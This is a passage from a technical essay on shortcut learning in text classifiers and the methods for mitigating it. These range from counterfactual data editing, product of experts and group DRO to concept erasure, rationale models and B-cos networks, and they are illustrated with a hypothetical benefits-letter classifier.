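| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same number of reviews. Replacing half of the originals with edited versions lowered the SVM's accuracy by 1.4 points on ordinary reviews and raised it by 33 points on edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell by 1.7 points and rose by 9.0, respectively. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the workers' style, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But the edits also raised BERT's accuracy on reviews from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from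 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same for NLI, asking workers to rewrite either the premise or the hypothesis. The same hypothesis then appeared with several premises and different labels, so the hypothesis alone was less useful for predicting the label. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 60.2% on SNLI, but only 44.0% when most of the training pairs were edited. Training BERT, which saw both sentences, on the edited pairs raised its accuracy on rewritten premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered it on ordinary SNLI from 77.8% to 73.5%.

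The method breaks the correlation between a feature and the label only if editors leave that feature unchanged when they reverse the label. When editors reversed a film review, they often reversed its rating too, changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Ratings still match labels in the edited data, so a classifier can go on using them. A studio that wants a model to classify reviews by their prose would have to tell its editors to keep the original ratings or delete them. Without such instructions, editors vary in what they change. When two of them edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average.

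Hand editing is also slow, at about five minutes per review, so researchers have tried generating the data automatically. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) raised accuracy on the HANS challenge set by up to 13.3 points, but by only 2.9 for the larger model RoBERTa-large. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a program make bigger changes to reviews than a careful editor would. In some settings, the program's reviews were better training data than the hand-edited ones.

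### The cost of balancing everything

Developers can also use adversarial filtering, which removes examples that a model finds easy, in the hope of removing the shortcuts with them. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this leads to an arms race, in which stronger models pick up subtler correlations and dataset makers respond by filtering more aggressively. When SWAG, a filtered test of common sense, was released, the best model scored 59%. On its successor, HellaSWAG, the best model initially scored 47%. Within a year or two, larger models reached 86% on SWAG and 93% on HellaSWAG.

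Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that completely balancing a dataset would remove the default assumptions that readers need. Brasília has been the capital of Brazil only since 1960, so the correct answer is different for a text about 1950. A dataset that paired "capital of Brazil" equally often with Brasília and with other cities would remove the correlation, but a model trained on it would have no answer for the many texts that give no date. They would rather teach models to handle constructions such as negation and sarcasm, and to ask or abstain when the context is insufficient.

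This is a good argument against removing every correlation, but not against removing a particular one. They accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations. The benefits office only needs to deal with features that are not acceptable grounds for a decision, such as the charity's phrase, which nobody needs as background knowledge about washing or cooking.

### Product of experts

A developer can also keep the data and change the loss. In a product of experts, she first trains a deliberately biased model that sees only the shortcut. She then trains the main model in combination with it, and uses the main model alone afterwards. If $b(y)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities that the biased and the main model give to label $y$, the combined probability is

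$$\hat p(y) = \frac{b(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} b(y')\,p(y')}$$

Take an example with two possible labels, where the biased model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 and the main model 0.5. The combined probability is

$$\hat p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, compared with $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$ for the main model alone. The example's pressure on the main model, $1 - \hat p$, falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the main model learns little from it. If the shortcut is misleading and the biased model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the loss is 2.303 and the pressure is 0.9.

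The benefits letters show why this works. A model that sees only whether the phrase is present will give "grant" a probability of 0.95 when it is present and "refuse" a probability of 0.95 when it is absent. The more probable answer is right for 950 of the 1,000 letters. Suppose the main model starts at 0.5 for every letter. In ordinary training, the 950 letters push it towards using the phrase with a total pressure of $950 \times 0.5 = 475$, while the other 50 push against it with a pressure of 25. When training uses the product of the two models' probabilities, these pressures become $950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$ and $50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$. They cancel out, so the main model has to learn to use something else in the letters that separates valid claims from invalid ones.

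*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested this on BERT with a biased model whose only inputs were how many words the premise and hypothesis shared and how similar the rest were. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.9% on HANS and fell from 84.2% to 83.0% on MNLI. A simpler method, which weighted each example by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label, did slightly better on both, reaching 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI.

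The formula assumes that, among examples with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to everything else in the text. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding one token that usually indicated the correct label and another that showed whether the first was reliable. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model. When the first token was random, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for a model that ignored the token. It had learned to treat the token as evidence against that label.

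To fix this, they let the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each example, with a penalty for ignoring it altogether. This raised the score from 42.5 to 51.8 on reading-comprehension passages with a misleading sentence added, but lowered it from 80.6 to 75.9 on ordinary passages. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test data to set the strength of the penalty.

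All of these experiments required someone to identify the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by training a weak model on the full text and treating whatever it learns as a shortcut. The risk is that the main model will learn less from easy examples that involve no shortcut, such as a review that calls a film wonderful, because the weak model gets those right too.

### A shift in the answers or a better model

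Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, show how much a product of experts can hurt a model's performance. They trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions from the website Quora, then tested it on PAWS, a challenge set in which nearly all pairs share most of their words. "How do I change pounds into euros?" and "How do I change euros into pounds?", for instance, use the same words but mean different things.

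| Training | Quora, duplicates | Quora, others | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Accuracy on the PAWS non-duplicates rose from 9.8% to 49.9%, but accuracy on the duplicates fell by 26 points. A model could produce both changes by answering "duplicate" less often. The average of the two PAWS columns is a better guide because it stays at 50% for any model that guesses, whichever answer it prefers. That average rose from 53.4% to 60.5%, so the model did improve, but by much less than its gain on the non-duplicates.

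Confidence regularisation, the method that Utama and colleagues propose, keeps more of the training signal. An ordinary model, the teacher, first gives each label $j$ a probability $t_j$. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of $\beta$, the main model learns to match

$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Suppose there are two labels and the teacher is 95% sure of the correct one. If the shortcut alone makes the answer nearly certain ($\beta = 0.9$), the main model's target for that label falls to 57%. If the shortcut misleads ($\beta = 0.1$), the target falls only to 93%. The main model still learns the right answer to the easy example, but with little confidence.

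For MNLI, this raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, about as much as a product of experts did, without lowering ordinary accuracy. It achieved little on Quora because the training data had so few counterexamples. Word overlap alone was enough to label almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. The biased model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the Quora pairs, compared with 12% of the MNLI pairs.

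Adding PAWS examples to the training data helped more. With 2,500 of them, plain BERT reached 71.6% on the rest of PAWS, and confidence regularisation raised this to 77.1%. A developer with too few counterexamples may therefore do better by collecting more of them than by adjusting the loss.

### Training for the worst group

Average loss lets a model make up for failures on a few examples with success on many. The 1,000 benefits letters fall into four groups:

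| Letters | Number | Accuracy of a classifier that uses only the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, claim granted | 380 | 100% |
| Phrase, claim refused | 20 | 0% |
| No phrase, claim granted | 30 | 0% |
| No phrase, claim refused | 570 | 100% |

Nora's letter is like the 30 in the third row. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$, training looks for

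$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

A classifier that fails on all 30 of these letters now has a high loss however well it does on the other 970. It can still lower its training loss by memorising the 20 and 30 exceptions, but this does not improve its decisions about new applicants. Developers therefore have to limit memorisation, for instance by stopping training early, and check worst-group accuracy on new letters.

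Last-layer retraining takes less computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), reasoning that a model may already represent the intended features even if its final layer gives too much weight to the shortcut. A developer trains the model, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Taking 20 letters from each group gives 80 letters in which the phrase appears equally often with both labels, so the phrase doesn't help the new layer predict the label.

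Eighty letters are few for a layer with several hundred weights per label, so the office would need to find more exceptions. Also, if the frozen layers have discarded information about whether an applicant can cook, retraining the final layer can't recover it. Ravuru and Srivastava report that this method's worst-group accuracy on toxic comments was only 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, and that their automatic groups matched this result.

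Both methods require a group label for every example used. Ravuru and Srivastava produced these labels with their automatic tests for surface patterns, and list other methods that infer groups from an ordinary model's mistakes. In the benefits data, the model would make these mistakes on exactly the 50 letters where the phrase misleads. In messier data, the mistakes would also include letters that an official had decided wrongly, and the new model would then learn from the official's errors.

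### Removing a concept from the representation

Instead of discouraging a model from using a concept, a developer can try to delete it. Inside the model, each text is a list of numbers $h$. Suppose a linear classifier can predict from $h$ whether a biography describes a woman, using a direction $w$ of length 1. Linear erasure subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

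If $h = (3, 2)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $w \cdot h = 3.4$ and $h' = (0.96, -0.72)$. Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for this text and every other, so $w$ no longer separates women from men. Another direction may still separate them, so the developer trains a new classifier and repeats the step until no classifier can.

Even then, the concept may survive in a form that no linear classifier can detect. Suppose two of the numbers have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, with every combination equally common. Neither number, nor any weighted sum of the two, is correlated with gender, so erasure has no direction to remove. A later layer of a neural network could still recover the concept by combining the numbers. Erasure can also remove too much, because a model that has lost all information about gender may be unable to identify whom "she" refers to.

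In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues remove smaller pieces of a model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. A person can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

The researchers tested the method on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone. They found the features that most influenced the classifier's predictions, judged which ones concerned gender rather than the job, and switched those off. On balanced biographies, the original classifier had mostly sorted people by gender, but the edited one mostly sorted them by occupation. After some retraining on the same unbalanced data,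 it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

This result is striking because data in which gender and occupation always coincide contains no counterexamples, which both group DRO and last-layer retraining need. A person supplied the missing information by deciding which features were acceptable. Most such decisions are harder than separating pronouns from job descriptions. For example, a feature that responds to the charity's tone might also respond to clear writing about an applicant's needs, and the person judging it would have to keep or remove both.

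### Debiased models can encode the bias more strongly

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that models that scored better on a challenge set contained more information about the shortcut, not less. They trained BERT on NLI with several debiasing methods, including product of experts and confidence regularisation. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's representation of a premise and hypothesis whether all of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise.

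They measured how easily the probe learned this using minimum description length, which Shinoda and colleagues later used for question answering. Their score is the number of bits needed to record the answers by guessing, divided by the number needed with the probe's help, so a higher score means that the information is easier to extract. For models trained on MNLI, the results include these:

| Model | How easily the probe detects word overlap | Accuracy where word overlap misleads |
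|---|---|---|
| BERT before NLI training | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary NLI training | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with a small biased model | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Debiased focal loss with the same small model | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Debiased focal loss gives an example less weight the more confident the biased model is in the correct label. Making this effect stronger also made overlap easier to detect. Robustness and ease of detection were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation in MNLI, at -0.26. Each comparison covered only six to eight models. Some debiased models trained on SNLI also became more robust while encoding overlap less strongly than before.

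This doesn't mean that the debiased models rely on overlap more, since a model can represent a feature without using it, or may need it to treat high-overlap pairs more cautiously. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the increase is not necessarily bad. But better predictions don't show that a developer has removed the shortcut from the model. If she later fits a new final layer for another task, that layer could use the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov see a parallel in Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who found that methods for removing gender bias from word vectors mostly hid it.

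### One shortcut in place of another

Training a model to avoid one shortcut doesn't determine what it will use instead. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two artificial cues each. They trained BERT to avoid one cue and treated the other as an unnoticed shortcut. In one pronoun task, the model had to decide whether "he" meant the sniper in a sentence about a sniper and a terrorist. The targeted cue was a word in the phrase that introduced the sentence, and the unnoticed cue was whether two introductory phrases matched.

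The table shows how often predictions agreed with each cue (50% means no reliance) and how accurate the model was on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Training | Agrees with targeted cue | Agrees with hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sequence starts with the larger number | Ordinary | 98.6% | 53.4% | 94.5% |
| | Product of experts | 50.2% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| Synonym or antonym | Ordinary | 90.2% | 75.0% | 67.6% |
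| | Product of experts | 49.5% | 100% | 70.1% |
| Whom a pronoun refers to | Ordinary | 92.4% | 72.7% | 50.2% |
| | Product of experts | 47.7% | 100% | 50.6% |

On the pronoun task, the product of experts completely removed the model's reliance on the targeted shortcut, but the model then followed the hidden shortcut every time. A developer who tested only for the targeted shortcut would have concluded that the method worked. Confidence regularisation did not increase reliance on the hidden shortcut, but the model's predictions still agreed with the targeted shortcut 68% of the time.

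Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden cue from the data, so that the model had no other planted shortcut to use. Accuracy on pronouns was 50.3% with ordinary training and 52.8% with a product of experts, both close to chance. On the simple number task, weighting the examples raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Debiasing therefore helped when BERT was able to learn the task and had relied on something easier, but it didn't give BERT an ability it lacked.

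The datasets are artificial, and real ones contain more than two shortcuts, which vary in strength. The researchers reached the same conclusions with a newer model, DeBERTa-large, but it is also small compared with today's chat assistants. UNMASK's repairs in 2026 were still on BERT and RoBERTa. Larger models can probably learn harder tasks, so they may gain more from debiasing, but these experiments can't show whether they also switch to hidden shortcuts less often.

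### Removed features that return through others

The simplest repair is to delete the unwanted feature from the data. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show with an invented lender why this can fail. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's relative salary, $x_2$ a score for the wealth of the neighbourhood, and $z$ a number for race that is positive for white applicants. Loan officers who discriminate directly set the interest rate

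$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

They take no account of the neighbourhood. Suppose that race and neighbourhood have a correlation of $r$, that salary is unrelated to both, and that all three have an average of 0 and the same spread. A linear model trained on these decisions without $z$ then learns

$$\hat y = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

because $r x_2$ is the best available estimate of $z$. If $r$ is 0.6, two applicants with the same salary and neighbourhood scores of 1 and -1 get interest rates 1.2 points apart. The model discriminates through the postcode, although it never sees anyone's race and the officers never looked at the postcode.

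Grabowicz and colleagues propose training the model with race included, so that it doesn't attribute the effect of race to anything else. They then average that effect over the whole population. In the example this leaves $\beta_0 - x_1$, the rate that a fair officer would have set. The method requires data on race, which a lender may not be allowed to collect. It also preserves any influence the neighbourhood had on the original decisions, so if the officers had used postcodes as a substitute for race, the model would too.

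The same thing can happen with text, where every document contains many possible substitutes. Suppose the benefits office deletes "I write in support of my claim" from all its letters and trains the classifier again. Suppose also that the words "our client" appear in 360 of the charity's 400 letters and in no others, and that officials granted 342 of those 360 claims. A classifier that grants every claim with "our client" and refuses the rest is right on 342 + 572 = 914 letters. It still refuses Nora's claim, and accuracy has fallen only from 95% to 91.4%.

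If the office tests the new classifier by adding and removing the old phrase, no decision will change and the repair will seem to have worked. To find the shortcut that replaced the phrase, the office has to compare applicants who had the charity's help with those who didn't, whatever words their letters contain.

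## Training and building models to decide on stated reasons

When the benefits office deleted the charity's opening phrase from its letters, the retrained classifier could use "our client" instead. A developer who bans features one at a time may never finish. She can also state what a decision may be based on, then train or build the model to decide on those grounds. The methods for doing this guarantee quite different things, and several guarantee more about the explanation than about the decision.

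### A penalty on the wrong words

One approach is to mark the parts of a training example that should not matter and penalise the model for responding to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), add such a penalty to the usual loss. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if somebody has marked position $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the model gives to label $k$. For examples with correct labels $y_n$, the loss is

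$$L = -\sum_n \log p_{n y_n} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards right answers. The second grows when a small change at a marked position would alter the model's log probabilities. The third is a standard penalty on large weights.

In an invented review classifier, the input $x_1$ is 1 if the prose is favourable, and the input $x_2$ is 1 if the rating is high. The classifier computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives "positive" a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Someone has marked the rating as irrelevant. With two labels, the derivative inside the penalty is $(1-2p)\,w_2$.

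Suppose training has reached $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1.5$, and the next example is a positive review with favourable prose and a high rating. Then $z = 2$ and $p = 0.881$, so the ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times (-0.762 \times 1.5)^2 = 0.131$. A training step of size 1 on the ordinary loss alone would raise the weights to 0.619 and 1.619. With the penalty included (and $\lambda_2$ set to zero), the same step takes them to 0.547 and 1.373. The weight on the prose still rises, but the weight on the rating falls even though the rating predicted this label correctly.

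Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal, as they are in the example. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger penalty made the model no better than guessing.

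They tried the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In training, the shade of the patch indicated the digit, but in testing it was random. A small network scored 96% on ordinary digits but only 55% on these. When they marked the patches as irrelevant, its accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. Marking every example may not be necessary. On a toy task with two equally good rules, marking 50 examples, 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training step included some marked examples.

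The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a gradient describes only very small changes and can be zero for a feature that the model relies on. A phrase is either in a letter or not, so edits to text are never very small, and a model could satisfy the penalty but still change its decision when somebody deletes the phrase. Marks, like attribution scores, can cover only words that are present. Nora's letter lacks the phrase, so the office would have to hope that training on the charity's letters also stops the classifier from treating its absence as a reason to refuse her.

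*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods that correct a model through its explanations. It uses three attribution methods to measure how much of each explanation falls on the shortcut. On digits with patches, the gradient penalty reduced this share from 23% to 0% when measured with gradients, which it directly penalises, but only from 60% to 32% when measured with LIME. Some of the remaining 32% may be noise in LIME, because accuracy was fully restored, to 98.8%. Even so, a developer who trains on one kind of explanation should check the result with another kind or, better, by editing the inputs.

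Rewarding a model for attending to the right places is riskier than penalising it for attending to the wrong ones, because it can respond to both at once. On pictures of clothing with similar patches, a method that rewards attention to the right regions left accuracy at 58%, the same as with no correction, while the gradient penalty raised it to 89%.

When nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, marking whatever it responds to most, and training a second model to avoid what was marked. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then picks the model with the best reasons. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, although some later models went back to the patches. For the benefits office, this procedure might produce one classifier that uses the opening phrase, another that uses "our client"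 and, with luck, a third that uses what applicants can and cannot do.

### Which objectives help, and which improve appearances

Marks can also show what *should* matter. Ying, Hase and Bansal, in *VISFIS* (2022), trained models to answer questions about pictures, using marks on the objects that each question depends on. A doubt hung over this kind of training, because an earlier study had found that random marks improved such models as much as human ones. They tested four objectives:

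- Sufficiency: give the right answer from the relevant objects alone.
- Uncertainty: spread probability evenly over all answers when only irrelevant objects are visible.
- Invariance: do not respond to irrelevant objects. One version trains on altered pictures, and another penalises the attribution scores of irrelevant objects.
- Alignment: produce attribution scores that resemble the human marks.

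The table gives results for computer-generated scenes. In the changed test, the mix of questions differs from the mix in training, so patterns learned from question wording help less. Stability is the share of predictions that stay the same when irrelevant objects are added, and agreement is the rank correlation between a model's attribution scores and the human marks.

| Objective added | Accuracy, usual test | Accuracy, changed test | Stability | Agreement with people |
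|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 36.8% | 78% | 0.29 |
| Invariance, altered pictures | 71.2% | 35.9% | 93% | 0.14 |
| Invariance, attribution scores | 71.4% | 38.9% | 76% | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3% | 38.3% | 87% | 0.09 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 91% | 0.16 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 80% | 0.37 |
| All four (invariance by scores) | 72.8% | 43.8% | 92% | 0.23 |

Of the four objectives used alone, only alignment made explanations look more human, and it also produced the largest gain in accuracy on the changed test. Looking human was not what made models accurate, though, because the combination of all four objectives was the most accurate, and its explanations agreed with people less than the untreated model's did. When Ying and colleagues replaced the human marks with random ones, accuracy on the changed test fell to 33.3%, below that of the untreated model, so the combined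 method does learn from what people marked.

An analysis of 4 million individual predictions found that when an explanation was faithful to the model, its agreement with people strongly predicted whether the model was right. In those cases, the model was right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. When the explanation was unfaithful, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy. A developer who trains for human-looking explanations without testing their faithfulness may therefore improve only how the explanations look.

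The scores for right reasons were also poor at forecasting accuracy on the changed test. Accuracy on the usual test correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the changed test, and adding sufficiency, uncertainty and stability did not improve the forecast. Ying and colleagues conclude that such scores may be less valuable than researchers had thought. That seems right for forecasting accuracy, but the scores are also useful for accountability, since an applicant has reason to care whether irrelevant details change her result even if average accuracy stays the same.

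Asking people to mark the words that support a label takes work, and people who agree on the label often mark different words. *HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) instead uses EZ-Reader, a model of eye movements, to estimate how long a person would look at each word, and compares this with the attention the word gets in BERT or RoBERTa. Each word gets one score for how strongly the model's attention links it to a label and another based on EZ-Reader's estimates, both scaled from 0 to 1. A word that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second has a shortcut degree of $(0.8-0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$.

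Ren and Xiong use these shortcut degrees when they train a second copy of the model on the outputs of the first. If an example contains many suspicious words, its shortcut degree $\beta$ is high, and the program divides the first model's raw scores by $T + \beta$ before turning them into probabilities. With $T = 1$ and raw scores of 3 and 0 for two labels, the target probability for the first label is 95% when $\beta = 0$ and 82% when $\beta = 1$. The second copy therefore learns to be less confident about examples with a high $\beta$. Another term in the loss trains its attention to be closer to the simulated reader's.

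Ren and Xiong report better accuracy on challenge sets for NLI, fact-checking and duplicate questions, with no loss on the usual tests. However, the time people spend on a word may not reliably show whether they accept it as a reason. Readers often skip short, common words, and one of these is "not", which models need for NLI. The simulation also uses only the text, not the reader's task, so it gives the same result for a person checking a review for its verdict as for one checking it for spelling.

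### Showing the model only the rationale

A stricter design cuts the model in two. A selector picks some words of the text, and a predictor sees only those words and chooses the label. If $h$ is a mask with 1 for each chosen word and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ stands for hiding the words marked 0, then

$$h = m_s(x), \qquad \hat y = m_p(h \odot x)$$

where $m_s$ is the selector and $m_p$ the predictor. Researchers have treated the chosen words as a faithful explanation by construction, since the predictor has nothing else to go on.

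*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that letting a predictor see only the words a selector chooses isn't enough to make it decide on what those words mean. The selector has access to the whole text, and its choice of words can itself carry the answer. Suppose the selector may leave one word visible in the review "Wonderful cast, clever plot. 8/10". Developers often train the two parts together to get labels right, so the parts could learn a code in which the selector shows the first word when the rating is high and the last word of the prose when it is low. The predictor would then answer "positive" whenever the visible word comes first, whatever that word means.

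The rating determines the answer, and the displayed word only signals it. The display marks "Wonderful", which looks like a good reason to answer "positive", but if somebody changes that word to "Dreadful", the display still marks the first word and the answer is still "positive".

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. It is a kind of label leakage, because the label passes from one part to the other through the pattern of the mask. Besides using position, a selector could encode the label by picking commas for one label and full stops for another, or by varying the number of capital letters.

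To test whether real systems leave room for such codes, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the decisions of three published models from the masks alone, with every word removed. On IMDB, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another. On news topics, where guessing gives 25%, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time. The results show that the masks contain information about the label that readers of the highlighted words would overlook. As the researchers acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictors used a code. Reviewers may often put their verdict in the last line, in which case the position of the highlighted words would carry some information even without a code.

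The selector can also mislead without using a code. In another of their examples, a reviewer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was short. The selector has learned to copy human rationales, and people rarely give the name of a country as their reason for disliking a film. It could therefore choose "negative" because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which would also answer "negative". In that case, training on human rationales makes the explanation look more reasonable without changing the basis for the decision.

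Hiding most of the text can also reduce accuracy. The three models made between 0% and 199% more errors than similar models given the full text, depending on the dataset. On IMDB the increase was between 13% and 22%, so an error rate of 10% would rise to about 11% or 12%.

One repair would be a selector that summarises the text without information about what the predictor has to decide. Jacovi and Goldberg think this would justify the usual reading of a highlight, but say it is hard to achieve and no current model does it. One of the three models they tested trains its parts separately, and its masks revealed less about sentiment in film reviews than the other two models' masks did, though they still revealed some.

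The repair they favour reverses the order. The predictor first decides from the whole text, the selector then picks words that support the decision, and a check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone:

$$\hat y = m_p(x), \qquad m_p(h \odot x) = \hat y$$

The model decides from the full text, so accuracy doesn't suffer. The selector acts afterwards, so it can't influence the decision. To make the highlights informative, it picks words that favour the chosen label over a particular alternative.

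This shows only that the highlighted words would be enough for the same decision, not that they produced it. The earlier classifier, for example, uses a review's rating if there is one and the prose otherwise. If a glowing review ends with "9/10", the selector could highlight the praise, and the highlight would pass the check even though the rating alone had decided the label. So the repair removes the misleading code by giving up the attempt to restrict what the decision is based on.

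### Models whose arithmetic is the explanation

Attribution methods usually explain a model that its developers built without explanations in mind. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, instead change the network so that its own computation splits into one contribution per word. An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, known as a bias term. A B-cos unit drops the constant, scales the weights to length 1 (written $\hat w$), and computes

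$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^{\top} x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With $B = 1.5$, the setting in the main experiments, a cosine of 0.9 multiplies the unit's output by 0.95 and a cosine of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.32. A unit therefore produces a large output only for inputs that match its weights, which pushes training towards weights that resemble patterns useful for the task.

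Without constants, the whole network reduces to a single multiplication $W(x)\,x$ for any given text. The score for a label is then exactly the sum of the contributions of the individual tokens. Unlike integrated gradients, this decomposition doesn't require choosing a baseline.

Developers can convert an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Wang and colleagues replaced the units in BERT, kept its weights as a starting point, and fine-tuned it on each task. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.1% to 89.9% on IMDB. Extra pretraining after the conversion raised IMDB accuracy to 91.8%.

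To test the explanations, they masked the words with the highest contributions, in steps from 10% to 90% of the text, and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell on average. The table compares the built-in explanations with the best standard attribution method for each model.

| Average fall in probability | News topics | IMDB | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, best standard method | 52 points | 58 points | 45 points |
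| B-cos BERT, best standard method | 58 points | 70 points | 45 points |
| B-cos BERT, built-in explanation | 64 points | 75 points | 60 points |

The two models might react differently to masked words, so the second row compares the methods on the same model. The built-in contributions still identified the words that mattered better. A different test combines several texts into one and checks whether a method assigns each label to the right segment. The built-in explanations also did best there on news and hate speech, but scored one point below one standard method on IMDB.

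Even when the contributions sum exactly to the score, they don't show exactly how much the model relies on each word. The multiplier $W(x)$ depends on the whole text, so deleting a word also changes the contributions of the remaining words. Deleting a word that contributes 0.4 may therefore not lower the score by 0.4.

More importantly, the design does not distinguish acceptable words from unacceptable ones. Among test comments containing the word "black", people had labelled 49.0% as hateful. Ordinary BERT labelled 52.9% as hateful, B-cos BERT 56.9%, and a version with $B = 2.5$ 73.5%. These percentages fit a group of 102 comments, which would make the difference between the first two models only four comments, but the last model is far worse. Wang and colleagues warn that the conversion can amplify reliance on spurious words, particularly at high values of $B$. Under stronger pressure to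 align, the model uses fewer words, and those it keeps may be the wrong ones. A clearer explanation can therefore accompany a less faithful decision, although it also makes the fault easier to find and correct.

### Deciding by written rule

For some decisions the acceptable grounds already exist in writing. A clinical trial, for instance, publishes criteria for who may take part. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* presents VERDICT, a system that uses a language model to read the documents and a logical solver to make the decision. It starts from a definition of an accountable decision-maker as a function

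$$\text{DECIDE}(y, x, \Pi) = (d, \gamma, \rho, \delta)$$

The inputs are the requirements $y$, the case $x$, and a set of policies $\Pi$ for handling missing information. The outputs are the decision $d$, a trace $\gamma$ of how the decision follows from the inputs, the assumptions $\rho$ that neither the case nor the policies establish, and the pivotal conditions $\delta$ that would reverse the decision if they changed.

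The definition comes with a test called self-faithfulness. If someone changes the case so that the pivotal conditions no longer hold, the function must return a different decision. An explanation fails if the reason it gives made no difference to the decision, as when the benefits office told Nora that her letter did not show a need for help with cooking.

Suppose the office adopted such a system and its rule was that applicants must need help with at least two of washing, cooking and dressing, and must have needed it for three months. Nora's letter says that she cannot wash or cook without help and that she dresses herself, but not how long this has been so. The steps would be these:

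1. A language model turns the rule into a formula with four conditions, one for each activity and one for the period.
2. It reads the letter and sets washing and cooking to "needs help" and dressing to "does not", each with a link to the supporting passage. If the office has a policy for missing periods, the system fills in a value and records that it did so. Otherwise the period stays unresolved.
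3. The solver checks whether any value for the unresolved condition would satisfy the formula. One would, so Nora is eligible, on the assumption that she has needed help for three months.
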